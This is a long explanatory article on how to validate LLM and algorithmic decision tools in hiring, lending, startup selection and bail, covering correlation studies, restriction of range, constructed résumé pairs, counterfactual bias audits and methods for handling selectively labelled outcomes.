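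| Candidates in the test half | Share who passed | AUC without AI ratings | AUC with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior roles (497) | 10% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Other roles (1,686) | 31% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| All (2,183) | 26% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Without the AI ratings, the AUC is higher for all candidates together than for either group alone. Junior candidates passed much less often, so ranking them lower raised the overall AUC, but that doesn't help an employer choose among candidates for a junior role. The gain from adding the AI ratings within junior roles is more useful evidence, although only about 50 junior candidates in the test half passed.

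Recruiters had already advanced all these people after seeing their AI interview results, so the figures don't cover all applicants. Aka and colleagues also could not rule out that some recruiters passed information from the AI interview to the hiring manager, in which case the AI's ratings may have influenced the outcome they were predicting. The researchers had no data on retention or performance after hiring.

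### Predicting job performance

HireVue, a company that sells video interviews, has compared its software's scores with what people did at work. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes the study. Four of the five authors work at HireVue. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software transcribes them. A model then scores the transcript for qualities such as adaptability and dependability, without using tone of voice or facial expression. Its inputs are the presence of particular words and the output of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that represents text as numbers and is much less capable than current LLMs.

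The researchers trained 30 people to rate recorded interviews and fitted the scoring models to those ratings. On interviews not used in the fitting, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers then compared the models' scores with job performance at five US employers.

| Job | Measure of performance | Workers | Correlation |
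|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales | Revenue relative to marketing spending | 228 | 0.27 |
| Retail call centre | Supervisor evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare call centre | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| Factory maintenance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation between scores and performance, weighted by the number of workers, was 0.24. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random workers would be the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlations with sales and customer satisfaction were slightly higher than those with supervisors' ratings, but the samples are too small to show that the difference is real.

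The models were much better at reproducing trained raters' opinions than at predicting job performance. An employer who knew only the first correlation, 0.66, could easily expect too much of the software. However, part of the gap arises because job performance was measured imprecisely, which lowers the correlation. Supervisors gave a single overall rating on a three-point scale after about three months.

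Human interviewers appear to do somewhat better. For structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, Liff and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.32 across 105 estimates from other studies. Nobody independently rated the interviews at the five employers, so the study can't compare humans with the models on the same cases. The difference could be due to the jobs or to how performance was measured.

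Aka and colleagues cite some evidence on retention from *Discretion in Hiring* (2017), in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who could override the score from an algorithmic job test. Managers who overrode it hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected. Because the algorithm scored a job test, the result is weak evidence of how well an LLM would judge résumés.

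An employer could run the missing test on its own files by having an LLM score the original applications of current and former staff, then comparing the scores with their later performance. Eightfold's researchers estimated that running GPT-4.1 would cost about $10 per 1,000 applications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) takes another approach, using pairs of résumés written so that one candidate is better qualified.

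### Restriction of range

A study of hired workers usually understates how well a score would predict performance among all applicants. Suppose a firm gives applicants a test marked out of 100 and hires only those who score above 80. Among the people hired, a difference of a few points may matter less than their health or their manager, so the correlation between score and performance is low. If the firm had also hired people who scored 30, the correlation would probably have been much higher. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

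A standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of hired people's scores.

The formula assumes that, at every score level, an extra point on the test goes with the same gain in performance and people with equal scores vary in performance by the same amount. Suppose the variance of performance among the people hired is 1. The scores account for r² of it, and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Among all applicants, the standard deviation of scores is u times as large, so the scores account for r²u², while everything else still accounts for 1 − r². The total variance is then 1 + r²(u² − 1), and r′ is the square root of the scores' share of that total.

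For HireVue's average of 0.24 and a u of 1.5, the numerator is 0.36 and the denominator is about 1.035, so r′ is 0.35. The researchers did not measure u, and r′ depends heavily on it. If scores follow a bell curve and a firm hires strictly by score, u is about 1.5 when the firm rejects the lowest 37% of applicants. If the firm hires only the top tenth, u is about 2.4 and r′ rises to about 0.5. If the firm hires without regard to the score or anything related to it, u is about 1 and no correction is needed.

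Sackett and colleagues (2022), whose review supplied the figure of 0.32 for human interviewers, argue that researchers have systematically overcorrected for restriction of range. This could happen with HireVue's healthcare call centre. The 259 workers there took the video interview after they were hired, so the company had not used their scores to select them. Those scores may have varied almost as much as applicants' scores, in which case using a u of 1.5 would exaggerate the software's validity.

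Liff and colleagues made no correction because they had little information about how employers combined the scores with other hiring tests. This was prudent, and it allows a fair comparison with human interviewers, whose 0.32 is also uncorrected. Anyone who compared a corrected 0.35 with that 0.32 could wrongly conclude that the software had outperformed the interviewers.

An employer can measure u by keeping the scores of everyone who applied. But the formula still estimates how rejected applicants would have performed by extending the straight line fitted to those hired. A firm that has never employed anyone who scored below 40 can't check from its own records whether the line holds below that score.

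### Startup founders

LLMs can be tested on venture capital decisions, where whoever makes the first selection has little control over the outcome. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 profiles of startup founders, mostly American, with their education, earlier jobs and any companies they had sold or taken public. The profiles include only information from before the founder started the startup in question.

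A founder counts as successful if the company later raised more than $500 million, or sold or listed on a stock market at a valuation above that amount. This describes 810 founders, or 9%. The unsuccessful founders' companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but had no sale, stock market listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $50 million seems to fit neither definition. If the dataset leaves such companies out, the models only had to separate great successes from clear failures, which is easier than an investor's real task. The outcome also partly reflects human judgement, because raising $500 million depends on other investors' decisions.

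Contamination is a particular risk here, because founders are public figures whom a model may recognise. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates, replaced each university with its world ranking, and gave the length of each job as a range of years. They then asked two models to identify 300 of the successful founders:

| Model | Identified with only the founder's name hidden | Identified in the final version |
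|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without web access | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |

Removing these details also lowered the models' scores. Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 45.8% had succeeded when the profiles hid only the founder's name, compared with 29.1% when the profiles were anonymised. The fuller profiles also contained more useful information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognising founders explains more of the drop. Anonymising the profiles doesn't remove hindsight either, because each profile names the startup's industry, and a recent LLM's training data may show which industries later boomed, information an investor in 2012 didn't have.

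Precision is the share of picks that succeed, and picking at random would give 9%. Of the nine LLMs tested, GPT-4o had the best F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. It found 16.2% of the successful founders. DeepSeek-V3 had higher precision, at 59.1%, but found only 3.0% of the successful founders, about 24 people.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the models beat human investors. In the real market, about 1.9% of comparable startups succeed, compared with 5.6% of those backed by leading venture capital firms. The firms' precision is 2.9 times the market base rate, and GPT-4o's precision in VCBench is 3.2 times the benchmark's base rate.

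As the researchers warn, these two multiples are not directly comparable, because precision doesn't rise in proportion to the base rate. If GPT-4o picked the same shares of successes and failures in a market where 1.9% succeed, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed. That is 3.9 times the base rate, so this correction raises the model's multiple. But real investors have no hindsight and can fund only founders who will take their money. On the other hand, their money and advice may help a company succeed, which would raise their apparent precision. VCBench is therefore stronger evidence that a founder's history helps predict success than it is that LLMs choose better than investors.

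Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later used GPT-5.2 to write screening rules as computer code in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*. One rule checked whether a founder had attended a top-50 university and had previously sold a company or taken one public. The researchers combined the rules using logistic regression and tested them on 4,500 VCBench profiles. Precision was 37.5%, higher than GPT-4o's, but the F0.5 was 25.0%, slightly below the 25.7% they list for GPT-4o. They appear to have chosen which rules to keep using all 4,500 outcomes, including the outcomes of the founders in the test, so even these results may be too favourable.

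### Legal requirements in the United States

US federal guidance on validating hiring procedures dates from 1978, when four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines address disparate impact, which occurs when a procedure disadvantages a group, even if nobody intends it to. A common warning sign is a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer in that position needs evidence that the procedure is related to the job, such as a correlation between scores and later performance.

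The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, and the practical effect on private employers is limited.

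The plans of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, affect private employers more. Constangy's *The Big Ten* says the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines and has a separate proposal to rescind their record-keeping requirements. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Seyfarth notes that existing requirements remain in effect until the EEOC acts. On June 24 the government had renewed its approval of the record-keeping requirements until June 30, 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

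New York City's Local Law 144 mandates bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to Anzenberg and colleagues (2025), and Sood adds that it requires public disclosures for certain tools. A bias audit compares how often a tool favours people from different groups, without using recorded outcomes. In the Eightfold study, GPT-4o gave high scores to its lowest-rated racial group 77% as often as to its highest-rated one, while the figure for Match Score was 96%. A tool that chose applicants at random could pass such an audit with a ratio near 100%, even though its AUC would be 0.5, meaning it had no ability to identify good workers.

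## Constructed cases with a known right answer

When no outcomes are on file, researchers use constructed cases in which the right answer follows from a rule. For example, a tester gives a hiring tool two résumés for the same job that are identical except that one lists an additional qualification the employer asked for. The tool should choose that résumé, and the tester can tell this without knowing how either applicant would have performed. A tool that chose at random could pass a bias audit, but it would soon fail this test.

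### Two rules for ranking applicants

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by five researchers at Princeton, states the rules as two axioms. It first divides the attributes a résumé might contain into those relevant to the job, such as skills and experience, and those that are not, such as the applicant's name. Let R(a) be the set of relevant attributes that applicant a has.

- Strict preference: if R(a) contains everything in R(b) and at least one thing more, the screener must prefer a.
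- Indifference: if R(a) and R(b) are identical, the screener must treat a and b as equal.

Suppose a job calls for accounting experience, Excel and German. An applicant with all three beats one who has only the experience and Excel. But if one applicant lacks German and another lacks Excel, neither axiom applies, because each has something the other doesn't.

### From job descriptions to résumé pairs

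The researchers collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology companies, from the job board Greenhouse. For each job, an LLM listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé with exactly the required ones. It then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications at random, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. For the equal pairs, it reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications. The researchers gave the two copies names, awards or memberships that suggested different races or sexes.

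This produced 2,361 unequal pairs of résumés and 4,448 equal ones. The résumés were new, so contamination is not a concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote some of them, in case models rate their own text more highly.

Nine LLMs then received each pair in random order, with the job description, and answered "first", "second" or "abstain". Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the better applicant, counting abstentions as misses. A coin toss would score 0.5. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs on which the model abstained. Psychologists normally use "criterion validity" for the correlation between a score and an outcome such as job performance, so these figures can't be compared with HireVue's 0.24.

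In the table, the first three columns of figures show criterion validity, averaged over the two LLMs' résumés. The last column shows discriminant validity for software engineering jobs.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
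| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 0.96. Most of the models did well when the difference was three qualifications, but much less well when it was only one. The researchers suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

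A tester needs to read the two measures together, because a model that always abstained would score 1.00 on equal pairs and 0 on unequal ones. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B chose the better applicant about equally often, in 74% and 72% of unequal pairs. But Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse applicant in 14% of these pairs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 2% and abstained on the rest. An employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter would much prefer Llama 3.3 70B's results.

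The wording of the prompt can shift this balance. When a person rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, and its criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

Scores were also somewhat lower outside the main test. Claude Sonnet 4's criterion validity was 0.97 for software engineers, 0.93 for nurse practitioners, and 0.92 on real software engineers' résumés, which the researchers took from Reddit and edited to create the differences.

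### How certain the right answer is

A miss proves an error only if the pair really satisfies the axiom, and some pairs may not. In one pair, the stronger résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, but the employer had asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the other applicant may already have had. In another pair, which the paper prints as an illustration, the stronger résumé has a line about AI translation tools in place of one about managing suppliers' service agreements and budgets. The stronger applicant therefore lacks something the weaker one has, and a recruiter could reasonably prefer either.

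In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and asked experts in those fields to compare some of the pairs. Even with the edits highlighted, the experts agreed with the intended order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements. In the rest, they saw no difference or preferred the other résumé.

The study also tested four newer open-weight models and found that the results depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score out of 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But when the models had to answer "shortlist" or "reject", Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker applicant less often for only two jobs. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for one software job from 72.0 to 59.5, yet shortlisted both versions of the applicant every time. An employer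 that asked only for a yes or no would not see that the model had scored them differently.

All four models also picked the stronger of two résumés far more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. A tester can detect this problem by running every pair in both orders.

### Changing one attribute of a loan application

A researcher can test whether a model ignores an attribute that should not matter by changing only that attribute in a real case. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

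GPT-4 Turbo treated a higher credit score as a point in an applicant's favor, as it should. US lenders may not use race in their decisions, so race should have made no difference. But the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and set their interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, they were about 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for the interest rate.

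When the researchers replaced the stated race with a typically Black or white name, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap even with race stated, and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. All eight models set higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the experiment ran in April 2024, so none of the models is recent.

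Bowen and colleagues also had repayment records for 1,000 other loans, all of which lenders had approved. Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. Yet GPT-4 Turbo, when given each borrower's race, charged Black borrowers more even after the researchers allowed for credit risk. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference in repayment, but such a difference wouldn't change the finding of unequal treatment, because lenders aren't allowed to use race even if it would improve their forecasts.

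In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) omitted applicants' race and changed the neighbourhood data. They copied 8,373 real applications from areas with large minority populations, replacing each area's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. Three of four small open models denied the originals more often than the copies. The gap was widest for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

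The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it denied both versions, it tended to give more reasons for denying the one from the minority area. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help any of these models, so a lender can't assume wording that worked on GPT-4 Turbo will work on another model.

### Changing the applicant's name or group

In the Princeton study's equal pairs, names alone had little effect on which group the models wrongly favoured, but awards and memberships that signalled race or sex had a larger effect. The models chose white men over equally qualified applicants in 14% of such pairs, compared with 22% to 25% for white women, Black women and Black men. When the models could not abstain, they again chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The researchers suggest that training to reduce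 bias may have overcorrected.

The paper also reports that models allowed to abstain favoured white applicants for software jobs, but its figures for race in those jobs are identical to its figures for sex, probably because of a copying error.

Older models can show the opposite bias to newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and most slightly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

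Such a gap understates how many decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two applicants differently in 5.8% of pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the total share of changed decisions, or flip rate, for 11 models on invented cases in ten fields, including lending and sentencing. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, flipped roughly 5%, so the 2.2% could be entirely noise.

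Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance. But one finance example replaces JP Morgan's top analyst with an amateur investor's blog, and a sensible investor might well trust the two differently. The indifference axiom applies only if the attribute is irrelevant, and the tester has to judge whether it is.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant once they allowed for the number of comparisons. But the models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

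### Varying many attributes at once

A factorial experiment combines every value of each attribute with every value of the others. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers created 10,800 profiles of software developers, varying skills, experience, reputation, price, education and name, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 combinations out of 10. Because the attributes vary independently, comparing average scores across the values of one attribute shows how much weight the model gives it.

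Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the site lowered it by 1.2, and having the wrong skills lowered it by 0.7. A female or Arabic name made almost no difference on average, but there were small effects in opposite directions. Among ideally matched candidates, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names, but they lost 0.071 points less for inexperience. A test that changed names only on strong profiles would have found the penalty and missed the smaller deduction for inexperience.

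Freelancers who charged less than the client's budget also lost points. Neither axiom determines whether this is an error, because a low price saves the client money but may also signal inexperience. The researchers propose giving recruiters the same profiles. This would show whether the model agrees with recruiters, but not whether the model or the recruiters can identify good workers.

### Why passing is not enough

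*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* says its tests provide "necessary but not sufficient conditions for validity". For example, a program could count how many of the job's listed qualifications each résumé contains, pick the one with the higher count and abstain on ties. If it reads the résumés correctly, it will score 1.00 on both measures. But if the employer's list has little to do with the work, the program will be no better than chance at finding good workers. Roy and colleagues likewise say that their experiments do not establish whether a model's assessments predict employment outcomes.

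The axioms also leave most comparisons undecided. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications and each applicant has a 50% chance of holding each one, independently of the others. For any one qualification, there is a 1/4 chance that applicant b has it and applicant a lacks it. The chance that a has every qualification b has is therefore (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%. Doubling this to include the reverse case, and subtracting the 0.1% of pairs that are identical and so counted twice, shows that the axioms settle about 11% of pairs. The share would be higher if qualifications tended to go together, as they often do, but many pairs would still involve a trade-off.

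Loans raise the same difficulty. A model may correctly favour higher incomes and lower debts when each varies alone, and still misjudge an applicant with both a high income and a large debt. To weigh one against the other, a lender needs repayment records to estimate how strongly each affects repayment.

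## Estimating outcomes for people who were refused

Selective labels affect every test on past records, because the records lack outcomes for people whom a bank refused or a judge jailed, and a model in use would have to judge similar people too. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decision system that the tester hopes to improve. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes in several ways, but each requires an assumption that the records can't fully confirm. The main studies below used conventional models, not LLMs, but the outcomes are missing whichever kind of model is tested.

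### A thousand applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 60 of those borrowers default. A model run on the same applications would also approve 600 people, including some the bank refused.

| Who approves | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and model | 450 | 30 |
| Bank only | 150 | 30 |
| Model only | 150 | unknown |
| Neither | 250 | unknown |

The bank's default rate is 10%. The model's rate depends on the 150 people only it would approve. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 30/600, or 5%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 180/600, or 30%. The file is consistent with either figure, so it can't show whether the model or the bank chooses better.

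To narrow the range, the tester has to assume something about how often those 150 people would have defaulted. The 450 whom both would approve defaulted at a rate of 6.7%. The bank presumably had some reason to refuse the 150, so the tester might assume they would default at between one and two times that rate. That would mean 10 to 20 defaults among them and put the model's overall default rate between 6.7% and 8.3%, which is lower than the bank's.

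This verdict depends on the assumed multiple. Both the bank and the model approve the 450, so only the two groups of 150 affect the comparison. The people whom only the bank approved defaulted at three times the rate of the 450, or 20%. The model does better than the bank if the people whom only it would approve default less often than that. If they default at four times the rate of the 450, the model's overall default rate is 11.7%, compared with the bank's 10%. A multiple of four would not be surprising if loan officers had phoned employers and learned which applicants were about to lose their jobs. The tester can't check this if the officers never recorded the calls.

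If a repaid loan earns 500 and a default costs 5,000, as in the earlier example, the bank lost 30,000 on its 600 loans. It would have earned 60,000 if it had also refused the 150 borrowers whom the model rejects, and the file supports this conclusion without any assumption about refused applicants. Lending to the 150 applicants whom the model would accept but the bank refused would add 20,000 if 10 of them defaulted, but would lose 35,000 if 20 did. So even when the model is better than the bank, the bank might do better still by using it only to refuse applicants it would otherwise have accepted.

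### Borrowing outcomes from similar applicants

The simplest remedy is to give each refused applicant the default rate of approved applicants with similar records. Lenders call this reject inference. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that credit researchers often apply a coarse adjustment to the approved applicants' rate. The tester should estimate the missing outcomes from loans that were not used to train the model. Otherwise, the test partly scores the model against its own predictions.

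The method assumes that, among people with identical records, those refused would have behaved like those approved. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail, shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data omit, and never release a young defendant who has one. Of 100 young defendants, 80 have no tattoo, and 10% of them would miss court if released. The other 20 have tattoos, and 60% of them would miss court. The tester sees outcomes only for the 80, applies their 10% rate to all 100, and expects 10 missed court dates if everyone is released, when there would be 20.

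The method also needs some approved applicants of every kind, a condition called overlap. If a bank never lends to people with a recent bankruptcy, it has no repayment records for them, and any estimate of how they would repay is an extrapolation from borrowers with no recent bankruptcy.

Some testers look for other evidence about the people who were refused. A person who was refused a mortgage may have a credit card, and a default on the card can serve as a proxy outcome. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy if it is as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones. In a medical study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts guessed how patients would have fared when treatment decisions had left their recovery unobserved. Such guesses may be the best evidence available in these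 cases, but experts can share the mistaken beliefs of the doctors who decided on treatment.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that other researchers have assigned a bad outcome to a case if decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. If every loan officer shares the same prejudice, this method will count refusals based on that prejudice as correct forecasts.

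### Starting from the most lenient officer

A method called contraction avoids estimating any missing outcomes. It requires several decision-makers who handle similar cases but differ in how many they approve.

Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 96 default. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 54 default, a rate of 9%. The tester removes the 200 of the lenient officer's loans that the model scores as riskiest, leaving 600. If 40 of the remaining borrowers defaulted, the default rate is 6.7%. Using only recorded outcomes, the comparison shows that the lenient officer and the model together had a lower default rate than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

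The result doesn't show what the model would achieve alone, because the lenient officer had already refused 200 people, perhaps for reasons the model couldn't see. If this officer is unusually good at spotting hidden risks, the result overstates the model's ability. Contraction also can't test approvals of people whom the lenient officer refused, and it fails if the officers receive different kinds of applicants. For example, a lenient officer who deals mainly with long-standing customers would leave the model with lower-risk applicants to choose from.

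### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used both contraction and borrowed outcomes to compare an algorithm with judges. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689, in which judges had released 73.6% of defendants. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers used that as the main outcome, which they called "crime" for convenience.

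The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on the released defendants in 80% of the working cases and tested it on the other 20%. The model used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. Its AUC among released defendants was 0.707. The researchers explain that this result can't show whether the algorithm would improve on the judges, because no algorithm could help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while even a weak one could help judges who released people at random.

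Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and considered jail too harsh. To find out which, the researchers compared judges of differing leniency. Cases go largely to whichever judge is working in the courtroom at the time, so judges at the same courthouse in the same month, on the same day of the week, see similar defendants. If judges rank defendants' risk correctly and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

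The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All the extra defendants that the stricter group detained could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only about a third did.

Contraction compares the judges' extra detentions with those the algorithm would have chosen. The second group detained an additional 6.6% of all defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to detain from those whom the most lenient judges released, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining an additional 2.8% of all defendants. Averaged over the four stricter groups, the algorithm's reduction was 75.8% larger than the judges'.

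Some of this success might have come from the most lenient judges, if they were unusually good at using information missing from the data. The researchers tested this by training a model only on defendants whom those judges had released, then predicting outcomes for people released by stricter judges. The predictions would have been too low if the lenient judges had screened out more hidden risks, but they were about right on average.

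Contraction only adds detentions. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers also needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, so they used the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm would have reduced the crime rate by 24.7%, from 11.3% of all defendants to about 8.5%. Or it could have kept crime at the same level while jailing about 42% fewer people. Logistic regression also did better than the judges, but the gains from gradient boosting were 25% larger.

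These larger figures depend on the borrowed outcomes, so the researchers tried a much harsher assumption. At each level of predicted risk, they used the borrowed rate only for as many people as the most lenient judges would have released, and assumed that everyone else would fail to appear. The estimated fall in crime was still about 14%, or 58.3% of the original estimate. Much of the benefit remained because it came mostly from detaining risky people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore recorded.

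This makes it hard to attribute the whole result to hidden information. In another test, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and then followed its predictions. It did better than the judges, which suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were more often reacting to noise than to useful facts.

Among 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009, the algorithm would also have reduced crime, including rearrest and failure to appear, by 18.8% at the same release rate. But all these policy figures come from simulations that assume judges always follow the algorithm, while real judges can overrule it.

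### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied such overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data from a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. They asked whether each judge's decisions led to more or less misconduct (a failure to appear or a new arrest) than following the algorithm would have at the same release rate.

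Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating across judges. In the example of the two loan officers, the strict officer approved 60% of applicants, of whom 9% defaulted, and the lenient officer approved 80%, of whom 12% defaulted. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at an approval rate of 100%, so the tester estimates that 15% of all applicants would default. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated separately for defendants below each cutoff on the algorithm's risk score, because the algorithm would release those defendants.

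The weakness is that no officer approves everyone, so the tester has to guess the shape of the line beyond 80%. Another formula gives a different answer from the same data. The lenient officer approved 200 more people than the strict one and had 42 more defaults, and dividing 42 by 200 gives an estimated default rate of 21%. Chen, Li and Mao show that this ratio equals the default rate of all applicants only if being assigned to a lenient officer raises a person's chance of approval by an amount unrelated to their hidden risk. They consider this condition overly strong. It would fail, for example, if the extra people approved by lenient officers were mostly borderline cases.

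Without such a condition, random assignment gives only a range. The lenient officer refused 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 96 of the rest defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would therefore be between 9.6%, if none of those refused would have defaulted, and 29.6%, if all of them would have. The estimates of 15% and 21% are both within this range.

Angelova and colleagues got similar results with a straight line, a more flexible curve, and a version that went only as far as the most lenient judge and set bounds for the remaining defendants. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

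The successful judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Estimating detained defendants' outcomes from those of similar released defendants would therefore be misleading for some judges, even if it works tolerably well on average. However, the successful judges were spread evenly across release rates. If New York was similar, its most lenient judges had no special skill that would have distorted the contraction test.

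### Limiting the hidden difference

A tester with only one decision-maker, or with no record of who decided each case, can still assume limits on how much refused and approved applicants differ. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the assumption was that refused applicants would default at one to two times the rate of approved applicants.

Rambachan and colleagues apply such limits separately to each kind of applicant. Among people with the same record, let m be the default rate of those who got loans and s the share who did not. If the people without loans would default at between a and b times the rate m, the default rate for everyone with that record lies between

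m × (1 − s + a × s) and m × (1 − s + b × s).

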